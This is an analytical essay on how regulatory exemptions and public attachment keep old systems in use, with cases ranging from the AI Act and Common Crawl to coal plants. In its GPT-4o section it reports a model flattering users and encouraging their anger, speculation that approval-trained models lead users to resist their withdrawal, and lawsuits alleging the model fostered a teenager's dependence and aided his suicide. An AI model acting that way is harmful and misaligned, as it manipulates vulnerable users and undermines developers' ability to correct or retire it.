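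Early entrants can also influence what the rules require. *Regulating AI* (Callander, 2025) describes a race in which policymakers try to learn what harms an industry causes while the industry gains money, employees and public sympathy. Officials may no longer be able to regulate the industry by the time they know what to regulate. The first companies can then lobby for technical standards that favour their own approach. Later companies have a reason to copy that approach, since standards written around it could otherwise shut them out. As a result, better alternatives may go untried.

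The 510(k) figures show a similar pressure to conform, since a device that resembles an existing one gets a faster review. This pressure can arise without lobbying, because a busy agency naturally compares new things with familiar ones. Callander's argument is about politics. He reasons about how the race may develop and does not measure whether AI companies have already obtained favourable standards. His clearest real example is the cryptocurrency industry, which became the largest political contributor in the 2024 American elections.

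Callander's first remedy is to give an independent agency authority over AI before the industry becomes too powerful, preferably a new agency that the industry has not had time to influence. His second is to keep the sources of political power apart, for instance by separating the companies with the most money from those with the most employees and public goodwill. Both would be easier to adopt early, because an incumbent that already has all of these advantages can use them to oppose either remedy.

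## How public attachment and cultural value shield old projects

Callander counts public goodwill among the advantages that make a rich industry hard to regulate. A single project can have it too. An encyclopaedia, a web archive or a popular chatbot may escape a rule even though no legislator exempted it for being old. Huber's old hazards stayed in use because an agency never acted against them, but these projects are also protected by what people think they are and how much people like them.

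### Four informal exemptions and how to recognise them

Officials may class a project as research, art, a game or an archive, so that a rule for commercial AI products does not cover it. The label explains the exemption if the same software would face the rule under another description. For example, a university's essay-marking program might escape duties that an identical commercial program has to meet, only because the university calls its program an experiment. If the university's program marks only old essays and nobody's grade depends on it, the lighter treatment reflects a lower risk.

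Legislators may also write a carve-out, which exempts a whole category, such as non-profit encyclopaedias. Carve-outs are easy to find because they are in the text of the law. It is harder to tell whether a project still fits the category years later, and whether it would have to change anything if the carve-out ended.

A company or regulator may avoid closing a project because doing so would anger its users. Good evidence of this would be a decision to close a project that was reversed after a protest, without any new information about safety or cost, or official documents that give the likely backlash as a reason for keeping it open. Popularity alone is weak evidence, since a popular project may have stayed open because it is safe.

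Finally, people may take long familiarity as proof of safety. American food law has a formal version of this. In 1958 Congress required manufacturers to show that new food additives were safe, but it exempted substances that experts generally recognised as safe. For substances already in use before 1958, experts could base that judgement on experience of common use in food. The sweetener cyclamate had this status until 1969, when the government withdrew it after a study found bladder tumours in rats. Long use had not revealed this danger, and slow or rare harms often go unnoticed in ordinary use.

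The inference is even weaker for software, which can change while its name stays the same. A buyer or regulator who cites years of use or the number of users instead of an error rate is probably relying on familiarity. Hospitals may have trusted Epic's sepsis model partly because Epic also supplied their record system, though this is a guess.

New projects can also benefit from labels, carve-outs and popularity. But old ones have had longer to gain users and a reputation, and legislators are more likely to have them in mind when they write a carve-out.

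### Research, open source and art in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. It also exempts research, testing and development on other AI products before they go on the market, except for tests in real-world conditions.

The research exemption covers only systems used solely for research. A university can build a program to study how recruiters rank CVs without the Act applying, but if its personnel office then uses the program to shortlist real applicants, the program is a high-risk system. The university does not have to notify anyone when it relies on the exemption, so an authority may not learn that the use has changed.

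The exemption for free and open-source AI systems does not cover high-risk systems, prohibited practices or systems with transparency duties, such as chatbots. An open-source hiring tool, for example, is not exempt because it is high-risk.

Providers of open-source general-purpose models get a different exemption. If they publish the model's parameters, architecture and instructions for use, they do not have to write the usual technical documentation or prepare information for companies that build on the model. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, and they lose the exemption if the model poses systemic risk. This division is sensible because outsiders can examine a published model, but they cannot tell from its parameters which books or websites the developer copied.

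The Act's transparency rules are lightest for artists. Someone who publishes a deepfake normally has to disclose that it is artificial, but if the work is evidently artistic, satirical or fictional, they can do so in a way that does not spoil it. A film-maker could presumably put the disclosure in the credits. Games have no general exemption, though most uses of AI in games are not on the Act's list of sensitive uses.

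### ESM3, a protein model outside the definition

A scientific model can also fall outside the Act's strictest duties without the research exemption. ESM3, from the American company EvolutionaryScale, is a family of models that design proteins. A user supplies part of a protein's sequence, its three-dimensional structure or its function, and the model fills in the rest. Biologists can use it to develop vaccines and treatments, but some researchers worry that such tools could help someone design a dangerous pathogen.

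*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) argues that the provider should be required to assess and reduce this risk, and that at present it probably is not. The Act places those duties only on providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. It defines a general-purpose model as one that displays "significant generality" and competently performs a wide range of distinct tasks. ESM3 performs several tasks, but they all concern proteins, and the definition does not settle whether a model can be general within one science.

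The European Commission's guidelines strongly suggest that ESM3 is not a general-purpose model. Their indicator for such a model is more than 10²³ FLOP of training computation together with the ability to generate language, or to generate images or video from text, whereas ESM3 generates proteins. The guidelines also list models of weather or physical systems as examples of models that are out of scope.

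This seems inconsistent with the rest of the Act, whose recitals include help with biological weapons as an example of systemic risk. When the Commission designates a model as a systemic risk, it must consult an annex that mentions biological sequences as a type of input and output. Another recital suggests that a model with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, should count as general. The smallest ESM3 model has 1.4 billion parameters. The guidelines are not binding and call for case-by-case assessment, so the Commission could still reach a different conclusion about ESM3.

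How much this gap matters depends on how dangerous the model is. Qureshi and colleagues divide a biological attack into seven steps and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier. They based these ratings on the model's documentation and describe them as subjective. They also cite researchers who think current biological tools are unlikely to add much to the real-world risk. EvolutionaryScale has said it excluded data on viruses and dangerous toxins when training the open version.

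There is also a problem with the computing figure in the argument. Qureshi and colleagues give 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the smallest version, but this almost certainly belongs to the largest, which has 98 billion parameters. A common rule of thumb is

*C* ≈ 6*ND*,

where *C* is the training computation, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens, or pieces of data, that the model reads in training. With 771 billion tokens, the smallest version comes to about 6.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, well below the Commission's indicator, and the largest to about 4.5 × 10²³, which is above it.

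Anyone can download the smallest version, but the larger ones run on the company's servers behind safety filters. If the Commission dropped the language requirement from its indicator and kept the computing threshold, the indicator would cover the filtered model but not the unfiltered one.

Qureshi and colleagues propose four remedies. The Commission could read "generality" more broadly and designate ESM3 directly, which they consider the easiest short-term option. It could also revise its guidelines. Legislators could amend the Act so that a model doesn't have to be general-purpose to count as a systemic risk. The EU could also use other laws, such as its export controls on goods with both civilian and military uses.

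A language model trained with as much computing power as the largest ESM3 would normally count as general-purpose, and its provider would at least have to document it. ESM3 is treated differently because it is a protein model. A new protein model would be treated the same way as ESM3, and there is no sign that anyone exempted ESM3 because it was well liked. The Commission based its indicator on language because it thought that no other kind of output gave a model such wide abilities.

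### Copyright exceptions and Common Crawl

EU copyright law favours research and culture more openly. The 2019 directive on copyright lets research organisations and cultural heritage institutions, such as public libraries and museums, copy works they can lawfully access to analyse them by computer for scientific research. Copyright owners cannot opt out. Anyone else, including an AI company, may also copy works they can lawfully access for computer analysis, unless the owner has reserved the right, for instance with a machine-readable notice on a website.

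The same directive makes large commercial platforms liable for copyrighted material that their users upload without permission. Its definition of those platforms excludes non-profit online encyclopaedias, non-profit scientific repositories and sites for sharing open-source software. The German-language Wikipedia shut down for a day in March 2019 to protest against the directive, although the final draft already excluded encyclopaedias.

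A copyright exception for research can also benefit companies that don't do the research. LAION, a German non-profit, compiled a huge list of links to online images with their descriptions, and AI companies used it to train image generators. A photographer sued because LAION had downloaded one of his pictures to check it against its description. In 2024 a Hamburg court held that the exception covered the download, whether or not companies later used the dataset commercially.

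LAION found its links in the archive of Common Crawl, an American non-profit that has become important to AI. Gil Elbaz, a technology entrepreneur, founded it in 2007 to give everyone the kind of copy of the web that only large search companies had. Its software visits billions of pages and saves their text, which anyone can download for free. For years its users were mainly researchers and small companies.

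Common Crawl kept doing much the same thing as in its early years, but developers began using its archive to train large language models, which need enormous amounts of text. A filtered version of the archive made up 60 percent of the training mix for OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020. In a 2024 study for the Mozilla Foundation, Stefan Baack found that nearly two thirds of 47 language models released since 2019 had used Common Crawl data.

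Many publishers blocked Common Crawl's software from their sites, and some, including the *New York Times*, asked the organisation to remove articles it had already saved. In November 2025 *The Atlantic* reported that the archive contained many paywalled articles and still held material that publishers had asked Common Crawl to remove. It also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had each given Common Crawl $250,000 in 2023. Common Crawl disputed the article and said that its software does not log in to websites or get around paywalls.

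Common Crawl falls outside the AI Act because it is an archive. The Act regulates AI systems and models and places no general duties on people who compile datasets. A developer that trains a general-purpose model on the archive must have a policy for respecting copyright owners' opt-outs and summarise its main data sources. It is unclear whether Common Crawl would qualify as a research organisation or heritage institution under the copyright directive. As an American organisation, it relies mainly on fair use, a flexible exception in American copyright law.

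Regulating the developer and leaving the archive alone has some justification. The developer decides what to train and sells the result, while linguists and historians of the web also download the archive's files. If Common Crawl closed, OpenAI could keep collecting pages with its own software, but a university department probably could not. A newspaper may still object, because it has little control over who copies its articles once they are in a public archive.

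Public attachment does very little to protect Common Crawl, since most people have never heard of it. The project benefits from being an archive and from its good reputation among researchers, but neither stopped publishers from blocking it. Website owners have therefore restricted it more than regulators have.

### GPT-4o's withdrawal and return

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and made it the default model in ChatGPT. In April 2025, an update made the model so flattering that it praised poor ideas and encouraged users' doubts and anger. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and said it had given too much weight to users' immediate reactions. Milder complaints about flattery continued, and The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) still describes a "people-pleasing" style.

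On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. It treated the change as a celebration and, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), asked GPT-4o to write its own eulogy during the launch demonstration. Users protested under the slogan #keep4o. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* reports that the company reversed its decision within 24 hours and restored the model for paying subscribers.

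The users had several reasons to complain. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analyses 1,482 posts from the protest, of which 402, or 27 percent, expressed attachment to the model as a companion or something similar. Others objected that they had built their work around GPT-4o and received no warning, or that paying customers should be able to choose their own tools. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes a Japanese user who had "cried all morning" and English-speaking users who simply found GPT-5 worse at reasoning. People who post during a protest are not typical users, so the 27 percent does not show how common attachment was among users in general.

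Attachment could be a safety problem. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model optimised to respond to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its withdrawal. This could happen without any intent on the model's part, because training on users' approval may produce the behaviour that later makes users defend the model. This is plausible, but a count of posts cannot distinguish this effect from ordinary loyalty to a good product.

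Later in August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself in April, sued OpenAI. They alleged that GPT-4o had encouraged his dependence on it and helped him plan his death. OpenAI denied responsibility. Seven more lawsuits followed in November, several of them also over suicides. The alleged events mostly took place before OpenAI first withdrew the model. Meanwhile, OpenAI kept GPT-4o available but began sending some sensitive conversations to a different model, which annoyed many users who had fought for GPT-4o's return.

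On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. OpenAI (2026) said that newer models now had the warmth and creative range users had missed, and that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. It gave no safety reason. The 0.1 percent figure probably understates demand, because people who did not pay could not choose the model. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so even 0.1 percent could mean several hundred thousand people.

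The protest therefore kept GPT-4o in ChatGPT for about six more months. Users' anger clearly changed the decision, since OpenAI reversed itself within a day and credited feedback from paying subscribers. When OpenAI withdrew the model a second time, it gave users 15 days' notice.

OpenAI's retirement of GPT-4o was also only partial. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* said the model would remain available through the API, which lets other companies build OpenAI's models into their own products. One version tuned for chat was due to leave the API on 16 February 2026, as VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* (2025) reported, but others stayed. People who could no longer choose GPT-4o in ChatGPT might still have been talking to it in another company's app.

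No regulator had ordered OpenAI to withdraw GPT-4o or allowed it to bring the model back. By coincidence, the AI Act treated GPT-4o slightly more leniently than its replacement, GPT-5. GPT-4o was on the market before 2 August 2025, so OpenAI has until August 2027 to meet the Act's duties for it. GPT-5 was released five days after that cut-off and, assuming it counts as a new model, got no such delay.

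### Wikipedia and the Online Safety Act

The United Kingdom's Online Safety Act 2023 places duties on websites where users can see content from other users, and Wikipedia already has to meet the general ones, such as those on illegal content and child safety. The most widely used services get further duties if they fall into Category 1. Under regulations that ministers made in February 2025, a service belongs there if it has either

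- more than 34 million monthly UK users and a content recommender system, or
- more than 7 million monthly UK users, a content recommender system and a way for users to forward or share one another's content.

Wikipedia has around 26 million UK users a month, according to the Wikimedia Foundation, the American charity that hosts it. It was less clear whether Wikipedia had the other features listed in the regulations, which define a recommender system as one that uses algorithms to affect how people may encounter other users' content. Wikimedia feared that this included its New Pages Feed, a tool most readers never see, which sorts new articles and predicts their quality so that volunteers can check them.

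Wikimedia was most worried about a duty to let users filter out contributions from people who had not verified their identity. Such filtering may work for social media, where each post has one author, but 11 people wrote the first sentence of a Wikipedia article about Queen Elizabeth II, and removing the anonymous ones' words could leave nonsense. Volunteers who verified their identity would also have to trust Wikimedia to keep it secret. One long-standing volunteer, who joined the lawsuit anonymously, gave evidence of threats against Wikipedia's administrators.

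Politicians had several chances to exempt Wikipedia. Wikimedia UK's Crompton-Reid recalls that several parties supported an exemption for public interest projects but that the government passed the Act without one. In 2024 officials considered leaving out charities, services without paid advertising, and recommender systems that were not integral to a service. They advised against all three because they feared loopholes and because more research would have delayed the regulations. The minister responsible considered online encyclopaedias that August and asked for no further advice.

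Wikimedia challenged the regulations in the High Court, but Mr Justice Johnson (2025) dismissed the claim in *Wikimedia Foundation v Secretary of State for Science Innovation and Technology*. He held that ministers could lawfully use broad criteria, even if these caught some services where content does not go viral. He found the human rights arguments premature because neither side had asked him to decide whether Wikipedia belonged in Category 1.

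But the judge added that the ruling was not a "green light" for rules that would significantly impede Wikipedia's operations. Any such rules would have to be a proportionate restriction on freedom of expression. He also pointed out that Ofcom, the regulator, might avoid the problem by deciding, for example, that volunteer moderators were not "users" when they moderated, or that the definition covered only systems that recommend content to users generally.

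Besides Wikipedia's reputation, the judge had evidence about its moderation that familiarity with the site alone could not provide. According to that evidence, volunteers removed content that broke Wikipedia's rules in a median time of 61 seconds. In 2024 Wikimedia received 664 requests to take down material across all its projects and had to comply with four. TikTok took down 63,723 items that year, after 375,899 reports of illegal content. The comparison makes Wikipedia look somewhat better than it should, since volunteers delete most bad material before anyone sends a formal request. The government also chose not to challenge Wikimedia's evidence.

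In July 2026 Ofcom's *Register of categorised services* left Wikipedia out of Category 1. Ofcom's *FAQs* (2026) say that the regulator carefully considered the judgment, but they do not explain its decision on Wikipedia. Wikipedia has far more than 7 million users, so Ofcom must have concluded that the site lacked a recommender system, a sharing function or both, as the regulations define them. Bradley-Schmieg (2026), one of Wikimedia's lawyers, calls this a "novel reading of the law" in *Wikipedia escapes Category 1 designation under the UK Online Safety Act*. The reading favours his client. Mondaq's *Challenging Ofcom Under The Online Safety Act* (2026) suggests that the judge's comments may have influenced the regulator.

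Ofcom put Wikipedia on a list of "emerging" Category 1 services because it has more than 25.5 million users, three quarters of the higher threshold. Being on the list brings no extra duties. More users alone would not put Wikipedia into Category 1, since it would also need a recommender system, but Ofcom can reassess it. Bradley-Schmieg calls future designation "an existential threat" and says Wikimedia will seek a permanent exemption.

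Wikimedia's lawsuit over Wikipedia helped to postpone rules for companies such as Meta and TikTok, whose position was never in doubt. Slaughter and May's *OSA categorisation* says that Ofcom had been expected to publish its register in summer 2025 and that the lawsuit delayed it. Figueiredo (2025), in *Wikipedia calls for reform of UK online safety rules after Ofcom delay*, reports that large platforms would not face new duties on fraudulent advertising until 2027, and that Ofcom blamed the complex issues in Wikimedia's case. The consumer group Which? had complained that the wait left people at the mercy of fraudsters. The lawsuit was probably not the only cause of the delay, because the court had already heard in July 2025 that the detailed codes would not be in force before 2027.

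### Popularity with customers and with regulators

Public affection for a service is not enough to keep it off Ofcom's register. Category 1 includes WhatsApp, YouTube, Reddit and the game Roblox. Category 2B, which covers large services with private messaging, includes the parents' forum Mumsnet, the running app Strava, and the games Fortnite and Steam. Because the thresholds depend on the number of users, popularity makes a service more likely to face extra duties. The register also lists ChatGPT's search function as a search service, only a few years after ChatGPT first appeared.

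OpenAI had a more direct reason to listen to its users, because they could cancel their subscriptions. It could restore GPT-4o in a day without publishing evidence or consulting anyone who might be harmed. Restoring the model did not change OpenAI's legal duties or protect it from lawsuits. Ofcom had to apply the government's criteria, and a court could review its decision. A provider has fewer duties when Ofcom leaves its service out of Category 1, so the public has a stronger claim to see Ofcom's reasons.

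The benefits of sparing these projects also differ. Wikipedia's volunteers can keep correcting errors without giving up their anonymity, and readers in Britain keep full access to the site. Common Crawl gives small research groups data they could not collect themselves. GPT-4o's return gave people time to move their work to another model, but OpenAI could have given them that time by announcing a retirement date several months ahead. Users who had become dependent on the model may not have benefited from more time with it.

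Wikimedia also argued that the regulations should distinguish a non-profit charity from highly profitable social media companies. Johnson saw no evidence that only profit-making companies pose the risks to public debate that Category 1 addresses. An exemption for every charity would have protected Wikipedia, but also any charity that ran a large social network with the usual recommendation feed. Wikimedia's better argument was that Wikipedia's readers mostly look up what they want to know, and that the site's algorithms mainly help volunteers check one another's work.

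## Why exempt systems stay in use longer

An exemption can keep an old system in use even if nobody likes it. A rule that covers only new systems makes a replacement more expensive but doesn't raise the cost of keeping the old one. Some owners who would otherwise have replaced their systems will therefore keep them.

### The choice between keeping and replacing

Suppose, using invented figures, that an old system costs its owner $1.0 million a year to run and does $0.6 million a year of harm to other people. A replacement would cost $0.8 million a year, including a year's share of the purchase price, and do $0.3 million of harm. Legislators then pass a rule that makes the replacement safer but more expensive, raising its annual cost to $1.1 million and reducing its harm to $0.1 million. The owner considers only her own costs.

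| Rule | Cost of keeping | Cost of replacing | Owner's choice | Harm to others | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 1.0 | 0.8 | Replaces | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| Rule for new systems only | 1.0 | 1.1 | Keeps | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| Rule that also adds 0.3 to the cost of the old system | 1.3 | 1.1 | Replaces | 0.1 | 1.2 |

The rule for new systems doubles the harm, even though any system that complied with it would be much safer. Extending the rule to the old system fixes this. The extra 0.3 could be a fee or the cost of an annual inspection. It does not have to make the old system safer, because it works by getting the owner to replace that system.

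The total is slightly higher in the last row than with no rule, because the rule costs 0.3 and prevents only 0.2 of harm. Legislators who weighed cost and harm equally would not pass it. If the rule passes anyway, exempting the old system adds another 0.4 to the total.

Let *o* be the yearly cost of the old system, *n* the cost of a replacement without the rule, and *k* the cost of complying. The exemption changes the owner's decision only if *n* is less than *o* and

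*k* > *o* − *n*.

In the example, the cost of complying, *k*, is 0.3 and replacing the old system would save 0.2, so the owner keeps it. If *k* were 0.1, she would replace the system anyway and the exemption would do no damage.

The delay also depends on how fast replacements improve. The owner in the example will switch after about two years if their cost falls by 0.05 a year, but after about ten if it falls by 0.01.

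### Coal plants under the Clean Air Act

The best evidence on this effect comes from American power plants. The Clean Air Act of 1970 mostly left existing plants to the states, and in 1977 Congress added New Source Review, a permit programme for new plants and for old ones that undergo major modifications. Under the 1977 rules, a large new coal boiler effectively needed a scrubber to remove sulphur dioxide.

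*Still your grandfather's boiler* (Bialek, Gregory and colleagues, 2022) cites EPA estimates that a scrubber for a 100-megawatt boiler costs $25 million to $150 million to install and $0.8 million to $2 million a year to run. Getting a permit for a new coal boiler took an average of 496 days between 2002 and 2014.

More than 40 percent of the coal boilers running in 1977 were still running in 2018. Legislators had expected the exemption to matter for only a limited time, because they thought a boiler lasted about 30 years. Senator Howard Baker told a hearing that most of the 200 coal plants then over 20 years old would close within 5 to 20 years. The National Research Council's *New Source Review for Stationary Sources of Air Pollution* (2006) lists 432 large coal boilers, 56 percent of the total, that in 2004 had none of the sulphur dioxide or nitrogen oxide controls it counted.

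In *Struggling for Air*, Revesz and Lienke argue that the grandfathering exemption was a "tragic flaw" in the 1970 law because it encouraged owners to keep old plants running, according to Oren's summary in *Struggling for Context* (2016). But the boilers' ages alone cannot prove this, because engineers in the 1970s may have underestimated how long a boiler could last.

In *Still Your Grandfather's Boiler* (2025), the published version of the 2022 paper, Bialek-Gregory, Gregory and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the exemption from the effect of age. They compared exempt boilers with boilers subject to New Source Review, using a new dataset of state rules on sulphur dioxide. According to the 2022 version, the comparison is possible partly because the programme covered large utility boilers first and smaller industrial ones only from the 1980s, so some boilers of similar age faced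 different rules. The researchers also accounted for each boiler's size, the sulphur in nearby coal and the price of emission permits.

They found that the exemption lowered a boiler's chance of retiring in a given year by 2.4 percentage points, or 60 percent, and increased its running time by about 1,150 hours, or 48 days, a year. If the annual chance of retirement falls from 4 percent to 1.6 percent and stays there, 62 out of 100 boilers will still be running after 30 years, compared with 29 boilers at the 4 percent rate. This is only a rough guide to the size of the effect, because real boilers become more likely to close as they age.

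Exempt power plants run more each year, as well as staying open for more years. A plant without a scrubber is cheaper to run, so a utility that owns both kinds will use the dirtier one more.

The estimate of damage is much less certain. It is up to $2.5 billion a year from sulphur dioxide in the 2025 version, but was up to $65 billion in the 2022 version. The estimated effects on retirement and running time grew somewhat between versions, so the evidence that exempt boilers lasted longer is stronger than the evidence for any particular damage figure. The 2022 version also found a smaller effect where states had strict rules of their own. This fits the example, since a state rule that binds old plants makes them more expensive to keep.

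In *Plant Vintages, Grandfathering, and Environmental Policy*, Heutel (2010) modeled how an owner decides each year whether to replace a boiler, how hard to run it, which fuel to use and whether to add a scrubber. Heutel fitted the model to data on about 1,800 boilers a year from 1985 to 1995 and simulated other policies. In 1985, 87 percent of the boilers were exempt.

In Heutel's model, removing the exemption from 1985 onwards led owners to scrap 350 more boilers in the first year, and by 1995 sulphur dioxide emissions were 60 percent lower than with the exemption. The result depends heavily on how the model represents the law. Heutel treated it as a tax on emissions per unit of fuel, which owners cannot reduce by running a boiler less. When he instead treated it as a tax on total emissions, owners ran their old boilers less rather than replacing them, and emissions fell by only about 5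 percent. He considers the first version closer to the actual law, which limits emissions per unit of heat.

Heutel also simulated making the standard for new plants 10 percent stricter while keeping the exemption. As the theory predicts, owners replaced fewer boilers. But emissions fell by 10 percent, because the boilers that owners no longer built would have burned coal. So a rule for new systems can slow replacement without increasing total harm if the replacements would have been fairly harmful too.

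Older studies also reached different conclusions about the harm. Heutel cites one by Nelson, Tietenberg and Donihue, which found that regulation made utilities' equipment older but did not significantly raise emissions. Levinson found no significant effect even on the age of factories in commercial printing and paint manufacturing. One possible reason is that pollution controls were a smaller share of the cost of a new factory in those industries than of a new coal plant, where scrubbers and other controls made up 20 to 27 percent of the capital cost.

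In *Vintage differentiated regulations and plant survival* (2020), Coysh and colleagues studied coal-fired units in 31 countries from 1962 to 2012. They measured how much each country's emission limits differed between old and new plants. According to Bialek and colleagues, the study found that plants retired significantly later where the difference was greater. This is weaker evidence of cause than a comparison of boilers within one country, because countries differ in many other ways, such as how fast their demand for electricity grows. But it suggests that the American result was not specific to American law.

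### What counted as routine maintenance

Congress had hoped that ending the exemption after a major modification would stop owners from running old plants indefinitely. Officials rarely enforced this limit for the first 20 years, and some owners rebuilt their plants piece by piece. Bialek and colleagues cite court documents describing Duke Energy plants that were often or always out of service by the late 1980s. Duke would normally have scrapped them, but between 1988 and 2000 it replaced or redesigned parts of the boilers, at several times the original cost of the whole generating unit.

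*The Economic Effects of Vintage Differentiated Regulations* (Bushnell and Wolfram, 2006) describes the dispute over what owners were allowed to do. In 1988 the EPA decided that the Wisconsin Electric Power Company's plan to overhaul several old coal units was not routine, and a federal court agreed in 1990. In 1992 the EPA adopted a more lenient rule that allowed some efficiency improvements even if they raised emissions. In November 1999 the government sued seven utilities and the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, over work going back 15 to 20 years. It sought to make them install scrubbers or close the plants, and to fine them up to $27,500 per day for each violation.

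The utilities said the EPA had changed the rules without warning and was treating the replacement of worn pipes as a major modification. The EPA said the projects had extended the plants' lives and increased their output, and that the law had always covered such changes. Both positions have some merit. Replacing a pipe is ordinary maintenance, but an owner who replaces every pipe over 20 years ends up with something close to a new boiler.

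A strict test for what counts as a major modification can make upgrades less worthwhile. In 2000, Detroit Edison wanted to replace turbine blades with a newer design that would have saved fuel and broken down less often. An EPA official ruled that this would be a major modification. The company went ahead only after agreeing not to run the plant harder than before, which reduced the benefit of the upgrade.

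In August 2003 the EPA issued a much looser rule, which would have counted a year's repairs and replacements as routine if they cost no more than 20 percent of the plant's capital cost. An owner could have replaced the equivalent of a whole plant in five years without losing the exemption. But an owner who can freely rebuild an old boiler has less reason to build a new one. Nash and Revesz (2007) argue in *Grandfathering and Environmental Regulation* that the Bush administration's approach would encourage some useful modernisation but discourage other kinds that are also useful. A federal court blocked the rule before it took effect and struck it down in 2006.

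The Supreme Court took up another part of the dispute in 2007, in a case against Duke that Rabinowitsh's *Bringing New Source Review Back* examines. Duke argued that a project was a major modification only if it made the plant emit more per hour. The Court allowed the EPA to look at emissions per year instead. A repair may leave hourly emissions the same but raise yearly emissions by letting a plant that kept breaking down run all year.

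In Grist's *Moving beyond vintage differentiated regulation*, the economist Robert Stavins argues that the threat of losing the exemption led owners to put off maintenance, which made blackouts more likely. He also says research has shown that the programme greatly raised costs and left the environment worse off than it would have been if the programme had not discouraged investment in cleaner plants.

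Bushnell and Wolfram tested part of this with data on nearly 900 coal units. Plants that already had scrubbers had little to lose from New Source Review, so the researchers used them as a comparison group for plants without scrubbers. In one of their models, plants without scrubbers cut capital spending by 6.1 percent relative to the comparison group between 1998 and 2002, when enforcement was strictest. Other versions of the model gave smaller or less certain effects. The plants without scrubbers did not become less fuel-efficient, and the researchers could rule out a loss of even 1 percent. *Enforcement of Vintage Differentiated Regulations* (2010), a later version of their study, again found lower capital spending but no discernible effect on emissions. There is therefore some support for the claim that owners invested less, but little evidence that old plants ran worse as a result, at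 least over five years.

Stricter enforcement may also have reduced emissions. *Averting Regulatory Enforcement* (Keohane, Mansur and Voynov, 2007) examines how companies responded to the 1999 lawsuits, which covered 46 plants. According to Bialek and colleagues, owners cut emissions at plants the EPA seemed likely to sue over.

Bushnell and Wolfram also looked at retirements, with mixed results. Plants in counties that failed the federal ozone standard were about three times as likely to retire as similar plants elsewhere, even though new plants faced the strictest rules there, which might have given owners more reason to keep old ones. The effect shrank or disappeared in states where many other counties also failed the standard. Owners in those states may have kept their old plants because they could not easily avoid the strict rules by building a short distance away. The researchers call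 this evidence "intriguing, but not conclusive".

### The chemicals law of 1976

Regulators knew much less about most of the chemicals that the Toxic Substances Control Act exempted in 1976 than about what coal plants emitted. The law required companies to notify the EPA at least 90 days before making a new chemical, but let about 62,000 existing substances stay on the market without any review.

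The EPA could order tests on an existing chemical, but usually it first had to show that the chemical might present an unreasonable risk or that people were exposed to a great deal of it. Without the tests, it often had little evidence of either. In 2005 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the EPA had required tests on fewer than 200 of the 62,000 existing chemicals and had restricted only five. The review of new chemicals was not demanding either, since companies did not have to test them before notifying the EPA, but a manufacturer could avoid the notice and the wait by continuing to use an existing chemical.

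The EPA spent about ten years preparing a rule on asbestos, and in 1989 it banned most asbestos products, with the ban to take effect in stages. In 1991 a federal appeals court threw out most of the ban. The law required the EPA to choose the "least burdensome" way of dealing with a risk, and the court held that the agency had not properly considered alternatives such as labelling or limits on particular uses. The part that survived included a ban on new uses of asbestos, so a rule meant to remove existing products ended up mainly restricting new ones. The EPA did not ban any other existing chemical under the law before Congress rewrote it in 2016.

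The 2016 reform dropped the "least burdensome" requirement and told the EPA to judge a chemical's risk without considering cost, though the agency may consider cost later when deciding how to respond. It also set deadlines, normally three years for an evaluation, and required the EPA to have evaluations of at least 20 high-priority chemicals under way by the end of 2019. The EPA must now also reach a decision on each new chemical before its manufacturer can start production, so the reform made it harder to bring new chemicals to market while opening old ones to review.

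The EPA has missed most of its deadlines, and by the end of 2024 it had issued final rules under the reformed law for five of the first ten substances it evaluated. One of these rules banned the last type of asbestos still in commercial use in the United States, 35 years after the original ban, and gave some chlorine manufacturers up to 12 years to stop using it. In 2025 the EPA told a court it would reconsider the asbestos ban, but dropped the plan within weeks. It also began to reconsider rules on other chemicals.

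About 42,000 substances on the EPA's list are in active use. At 20 evaluations every three years, evaluating them all would take 6,300 years. Most probably don't need a full evaluation, but an agency needs some information about each substance to know which ones do. A regulator who inherited thousands of unregistered AI systems would have the same difficulty, and it would be worse in one respect, because a program's properties change, unlike a chemical's. But if the provider gives access, a regulator can test a program on thousands of cases in an afternoon, whereas a cancer study in animals takes years.

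### How long AI systems last

The keep-or-replace example also applies to AI, but AI has improved so quickly that the saving from replacement can soon exceed the cost of complying. A company that provides AI over the internet can also replace it for all users at once. GPT-4o lasted only 21 months in ChatGPT, even with the reprieve its users won. When companies replace products this quickly, those exempted for staying unchanged may be retired before the exemption does much damage.

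Customers replace systems more slowly when they have to do the work themselves. Epic offered hospitals a better version of its sepsis model, but many with the first version had not switched three years later. An exemption doesn't explain the delay, because the rules treated both versions the same. Switching took work, such as adjusting the model to local patients and deciding when it should raise an alarm. That work is part of the cost of replacement, *n*, and where there is a lot of it, even a modest compliance cost could be enough to make a customer keep the old system.

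Public bodies replace their systems even more slowly. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2019 that ten important US federal computer systems most in need of replacement were between about 8 and 51 years old. In Britain, the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee reported in March 2025 that an estimated 28 percent of central government's systems ran on outdated technology, and that 21 of the 72 riskiest had no funding to fix them. These figures cover computer systems in general, and official statistics rarely give the age of AI systems separately, so the figures are only a guide to how long AI might last in the same offices.

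Some statistical scoring systems have lasted a long time. Prison and probation staff in England and Wales have used the Offender Assessment System since 2001 to help estimate whether someone will reoffend. France's family benefits agency has scored claimants since about 2010 to decide whose payments to check. Both systems' formulas have been revised, which makes their age hard to state, since a benefits office may have used a scoring system for 15 years but its current model for only two.

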